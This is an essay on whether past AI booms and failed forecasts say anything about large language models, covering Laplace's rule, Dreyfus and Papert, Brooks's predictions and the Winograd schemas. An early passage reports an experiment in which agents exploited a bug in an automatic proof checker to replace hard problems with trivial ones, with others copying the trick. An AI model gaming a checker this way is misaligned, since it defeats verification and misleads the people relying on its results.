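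The mathematical results are impressive. In September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Formal recognition of the Navier–Stokes result will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires two years of scrutiny after publication.

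Even with a Lean proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

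Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check a proof in minutes, whoever wrote it. Researchers can test a new training method only by training a model with it and measuring the result. Engadget reports that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has left to found a company that aims to automate this loop of experiments. Small experiments take little compute but can give misleading results, and in 2017 they might have led an automated researcher to drop the transformer.

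## How much can these episodes tell us about the next one?

People who doubt that language models will reach general intelligence often appeal to history as well as to the models' own weaknesses. The historical argument is short:

1. Earlier paradigms in AI made fast progress at first and then stopped far short of general intelligence.
2. Large language models are like those paradigms.
3. So large language models will probably stop short too.

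The first premise is true, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Every past method fell short of general intelligence, including those that did everything their builders had promised. Every attempt at a powered aeroplane had also failed by 1902, and the Wright brothers flew one the next year.

### Counting the failures

After n failures in a row, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that the attempts are independent, that they all have the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance is equally likely before the first attempt.

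Counting heuristic search, perceptrons, rule-based translation, expert systems and Cyc as five failures gives a one in seven chance of success, or 14 per cent. But four of the five relied on symbols and rules that people wrote, and the perceptron is an ancestor of today's neural networks. If those four count as a single failure of symbolic AI and the perceptron is left out, the chance is one in three.

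The five cases are hardly independent. The same few people and funding agencies appear in several of them, and most of the early programs ran on computers with tiny memories. A set of n cases with an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five cases with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.7 independent ones, for which Laplace's rule gives 27 per cent. Nobody has measured the correlation, so none of these percentages is a forecast, and they only show how much the answer depends on how the cases are counted.

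The answer also depends on which cases are chosen. Someone who looks for past paradigms in accounts of AI winters will find failures, and will seldom come across successes such as chess search and the plain neural networks that read handwritten digits, both of which reached their goals largely through more computing power.

A list also depends on when someone writes it. By 1970 most AI researchers considered neural networks dead. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted in 1988 that two histories of the field did not mention Rosenblatt. They called it a "retrospective illusion" to think that symbolic AI had won because it was on the right track. A historian writing then would have listed the early neural networks that led to today's language models among the failures.

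### Which likenesses matter

Language models resemble expert systems in the money they attract and the promises their sellers make. Unlike expert systems, they learn from data, cover many subjects with one system, and have been measured for years. A critic and a supporter can each pick the features that suit them, so the second premise needs a rule for choosing. A sensible rule is to count only the features that made the earlier methods stop progressing.

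By that rule, the earlier episodes are mostly unlike the current one. The General Problem Solver needed a programmer to supply knowledge of each new subject, XCON needed people to revise its rules every week, and the perceptron could not represent the answers to some problems. None of these limitations applies directly to language models.

One reason earlier systems stalled may apply again. STUDENT and SHRDLU did well because they could check their interpretations, STUDENT against a set of equations it could solve and SHRDLU against a complete model of some blocks. Reasoning models also learn most easily from problems whose answers a computer can check. If their skill doesn't transfer to work without such a check, they will have stalled for much the same reason.

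Exaggerated promises are weaker evidence. Rosenblatt's forecasts of 1958 went far beyond his evidence, yet machines now recognise people and translate speech, as he said they would. Backers of a method often promise too much whether or not it is about to succeed, so their promises are more useful for judging how far to trust backers than for judging the method.

### What the collected forecasts show

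Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The experts disagreed widely, and the most common forecast put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of other people. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed.

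Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that 46 came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made five before 1971, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s made 18, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts worked with MIRI, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist circle. Collectors with other contacts might have found quite different predictions.

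The collection has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated computing power to the brain's estimated level and had little to do with expert systems. This fits Muehlhauser's wider conclusion that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. If he is right, the expert systems boom, which was mostly about narrow products, is a poor example of a failed forecast of general intelligence, so one of the best-known cases no longer supports the argument from history.

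Most early publications on AI gave no timetable. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, which would make the early field look more optimistic than it was.

Newer surveys are larger but not obviously more reliable. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters of general intelligence can't check their accuracy, because they have no forecasts with known outcomes. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time it takes to put machines to work, but changes in wording alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

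### Dreyfus in 1965

Perhaps the doubters did better than the optimists. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the most substantial early critique, Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Each began with success at easy tasks, or poor work on hard ones, and then slowed down. He complained that in nine years chess programs had gone from playing badly on a six-by-six board to playing badly on a full one. In 1960 the builder of a geometry program had expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they had not.

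Dreyfus thought the programs were getting stuck where people use abilities that the programs lacked. He named three:

- Fringe consciousness is a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts to count out moves.
- People can tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had to make this distinction themselves when they gave their program a planning method, by sorting twelve operators into eight that mattered and four that did not.
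- People tolerate ambiguity. A reader settles the meaning of a word only as far as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any, and so would go round in a circle.

He illustrated the first of these with a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish if it examined every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

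He then divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged what digital computers could do in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word dictionaries, memory games | Programmable | Programs do it |
| Simple formal | Checkers, reading typed pages | Programmable | Programs do it |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, hard proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016 |
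| Non-formal | Translation, riddles, distorted patterns | Out of reach | Neural networks on digital computers now do much of it well |

He thought the last area would have to wait for an entirely different sort of machine, of which the brain was the only known example. Until then, he thought people and computers should share the work. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had got quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold. Physicists eventually turned lead into gold, but they did it by changing atomic nuclei.

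### Papert's reply

Papert's rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, separated three claims: that computers have some limit in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was near. He thought the first was either vague or just as true of people. For example, a program that bets on horse races might overlook a horse's allergy, but so would most human gamblers.

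Papert said the evidence for stagnation came almost entirely from the earliest and simplest programs. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and then lost to Richard Greenblatt's program while another of his articles was in press. Dreyfus replied that he had stated a fact about 1965, not made a prediction. Papert asked what a claim about the limits of computers could mean if Dreyfus answered counterexamples this way.

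Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had said that checkers programs succeeded partly because they could explore every possibility up to twenty moves deep. With about seven legal moves at each turn, there are 7<sup>20</sup>, or 80 quadrillion, sequences of that length, which would take about 2,500 years to explore at a million a second. Dreyfus also never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better.

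Papert was also unpersuaded by the argument that understanding words is circular. He gave the example of the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, where neither x nor y can be fixed before the other, but the two equations together give x = 100 and y = 1. He also asked whether a chess program plays badly because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer.

Papert was mostly right on these points of logic, but his own expectations were less accurate. He distinguished absolute barriers from a lack of theory, money or people. He thought money and people mattered most, because he believed intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and the operations that use it. Cyc later tested a version of that view, at great expense. Papert also dismissed people as romantics if they expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, but today's networks start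 from random weights and organise themselves through training.

Later systems support part of Dreyfus's diagnosis. AlphaGo's policy network picks out promising moves before the search begins, which is roughly what he thought fringe consciousness did for human players, and the program was far weaker without it. Dreyfus had therefore noticed a real gap in the programs of his time, but a machine could sometimes succeed without filling it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching through possible moves.

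Muehlhauser had expected the 1965 paper to be poor. After reading it, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, and found that AI researchers had seldom answered them fairly. He takes "digital computer" in the paper to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus would not have made his worst error, but the reading is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, where Dreyfus looks forward to "non-digital automata". Muehlhauser also admits that he cannot know what he would have thought of the paper without fifty years of hindsight.

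### Shannon, Pierce and McCarthy

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expressed the same doubt more carefully at a panel discussion in 1961. He said a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, but only if someone could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a computer whose components worked in groups, with no single component doing a simple, easily described job. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent.

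This is a fair description of a trained neural network, in which many numbers together represent a word. Shannon wrongly thought that the hardware would probably be ready if someone solved the theoretical problem within a few years. He also expected the wrong method to advance first. In 1963 he predicted remarkable progress in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, and little from models of nerve cells without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The breakthrough that neural networks needed was a training method, which came from mathematics.

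At the 1961 discussion, John McCarthy told John Pierce, who later led the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation, that Pierce's picture of computers was static. Minsky added that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Pierce asked how long they would have to wait. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40.

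The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977, McCarthy was asking for conceptual breakthroughs and gave a range of five to 500 years, which hardly any outcome could contradict. His demand for the Einsteins before the Manhattan Project, meaning new ideas before a huge engineering effort, was more informative. It fits what followed, since backpropagation and the transformer both came before the enormous training budgets. But he did not say what the breakthroughs would have to achieve, so almost any good idea would count.

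### Brooks checks his own record

Few forecasters revisit their predictions. Brooks (1988), in *AI*, described a cycle in which each new method convinces people that they have found the key to intelligence. One of his examples of misplaced hope was a 1949 book in which Edmund Berkeley imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Another was a Stanford professor who, Brooks said, predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete within a year because people would talk to neural networks in English.

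In 2025 Brooks reviewed the column. Computers now take dictation and translate, and language models write programs on request, so both predictions were right about the direction. He still thought they were unwarranted at the time. By his figures, the machines that translate today are about 100 billion times faster than the ones that impressed Berkeley.

Brooks also looked up the professor's paper and found that he himself had exaggerated. The professor, Bernard Widrow, had proposed using 1,500 adjustable weights to build a computer that people would teach "with the language of men". Stories about old hype can be exaggerated too, as with the quotation in *Life* that Minsky denied.

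In January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every year. One was that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, and that it would be something people were already working on. In 2024 he said that large language models had fulfilled this prediction. They arrived on time, but they are deep networks, so a stricter judge could mark the prediction wrong. A dated forecast is still hard to score if the event it predicts is open to interpretation.

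### The rise and fall of the Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that seemed to avoid this problem. He modelled it on Terry Winograd's sentences about the councillors and the demonstrators. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2012 paper by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, presented it as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase.

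Pairing the sentences blocks many shortcuts. A program that always chooses the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so that program scores 50 per cent on average, the same as guessing. The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve from words that often occur together, such as "racecar" and "fast".

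For years the test looked very hard. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58 per cent, and the organisers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, records that nobody won a prize. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that a 2018 system scored 57.1 per cent on the standard collection. Random guessing would score at least that high about once in a hundred tries.

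Then researchers solved most of the test within a year. In May 2019 a group led by Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, reached 72.5 per cent with a language model, and in November another group reached 90.1 per cent. As with the ARC-AGI puzzles, scores had been low for years, with almost no sign that they were about to rise.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. Several of them had helped create or promote the test, so they were giving up their own earlier view. They credited people who had warned them. Douglas Hofstadter, whose expectation about chess had already failed, wrote to Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, had said that a smart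 graduate student could probably solve it.

The successful models had trained on many similar problems, which supports Hofstadter's view. So does a result from Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, the group that scored 90.1 per cent. They built a much larger set of problems, WinoGrande, and used a program to remove those that could be guessed from word associations. Their model scored 79 per cent on it, while people scored 94 per cent.

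But this evidence is about models from 2019. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande with only five worked examples, so training on thousands of similar problems cannot be the whole explanation. A model that handles new sentences about trophies, potatoes and college fees has presumably learned something about size, weight and gratitude. Whether that counts as common sense depends on how well the knowledge applies to situations unlike the test, which the schemas cannot measure.

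### Two predictions that sound alike

Critics of AI have often predicted both that a particular method will stall and that a machine will need a particular ability to do a certain task.

| Who | This method will stall | Only a machine with X can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Translation programs of the time will not match qualified people: right | No imaginable program could work out which kind of pen held the box: wrong |
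| Dreyfus, 1965 | The symbolic programs of the time will not master everyday language or perception: right | These tasks need a non-digital machine: wrong |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Perceptrons with limited connections cannot compute parity: right. Adding layers will be sterile: wrong | — |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | — | Beating everyone at chess takes general intelligence: wrong |
| Levesque, 2011 | — | Winograd schemas require common sense: later disowned by several organisers |
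| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall: wrong about what models could soon do | — |

The table can't give a reliable success rate, because these are famous cases and people have probably forgotten many sceptics whose objections failed quickly. Comparing one person's two predictions avoids some of this bias. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both understood the programs of their day well but were wrong about programs that nobody had written yet.

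A critic can justify the first kind of prediction by studying one method. The second kind covers every method anyone might invent, and critics have usually supported it by describing how people do the task. Papert warned against this in 1968, writing that our impression of how our minds work does not tell us how a machine must work to get the same result.

The first kind also fails when a critic extends it from one method to a whole family of methods. Minsky and Papert had a proof for one design but only a guess about its extensions, and Marcus's term "deep learning" also covered models that did not exist yet.

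The second kind holds up better when it specifies less about what is needed. Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, and he left open how a machine might acquire it. Many people would say that language models have such a notion, and those who disagree usually define "meaning" more strictly.

Current doubts about language models divide in the same way. Some people say that a model with fixed weights will not learn an unfamiliar job over several months. That claim is about one method, and an employer could test it. Others say that only a machine with a body could ever learn the job, which is the kind of prediction that Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Hofstadter got wrong.
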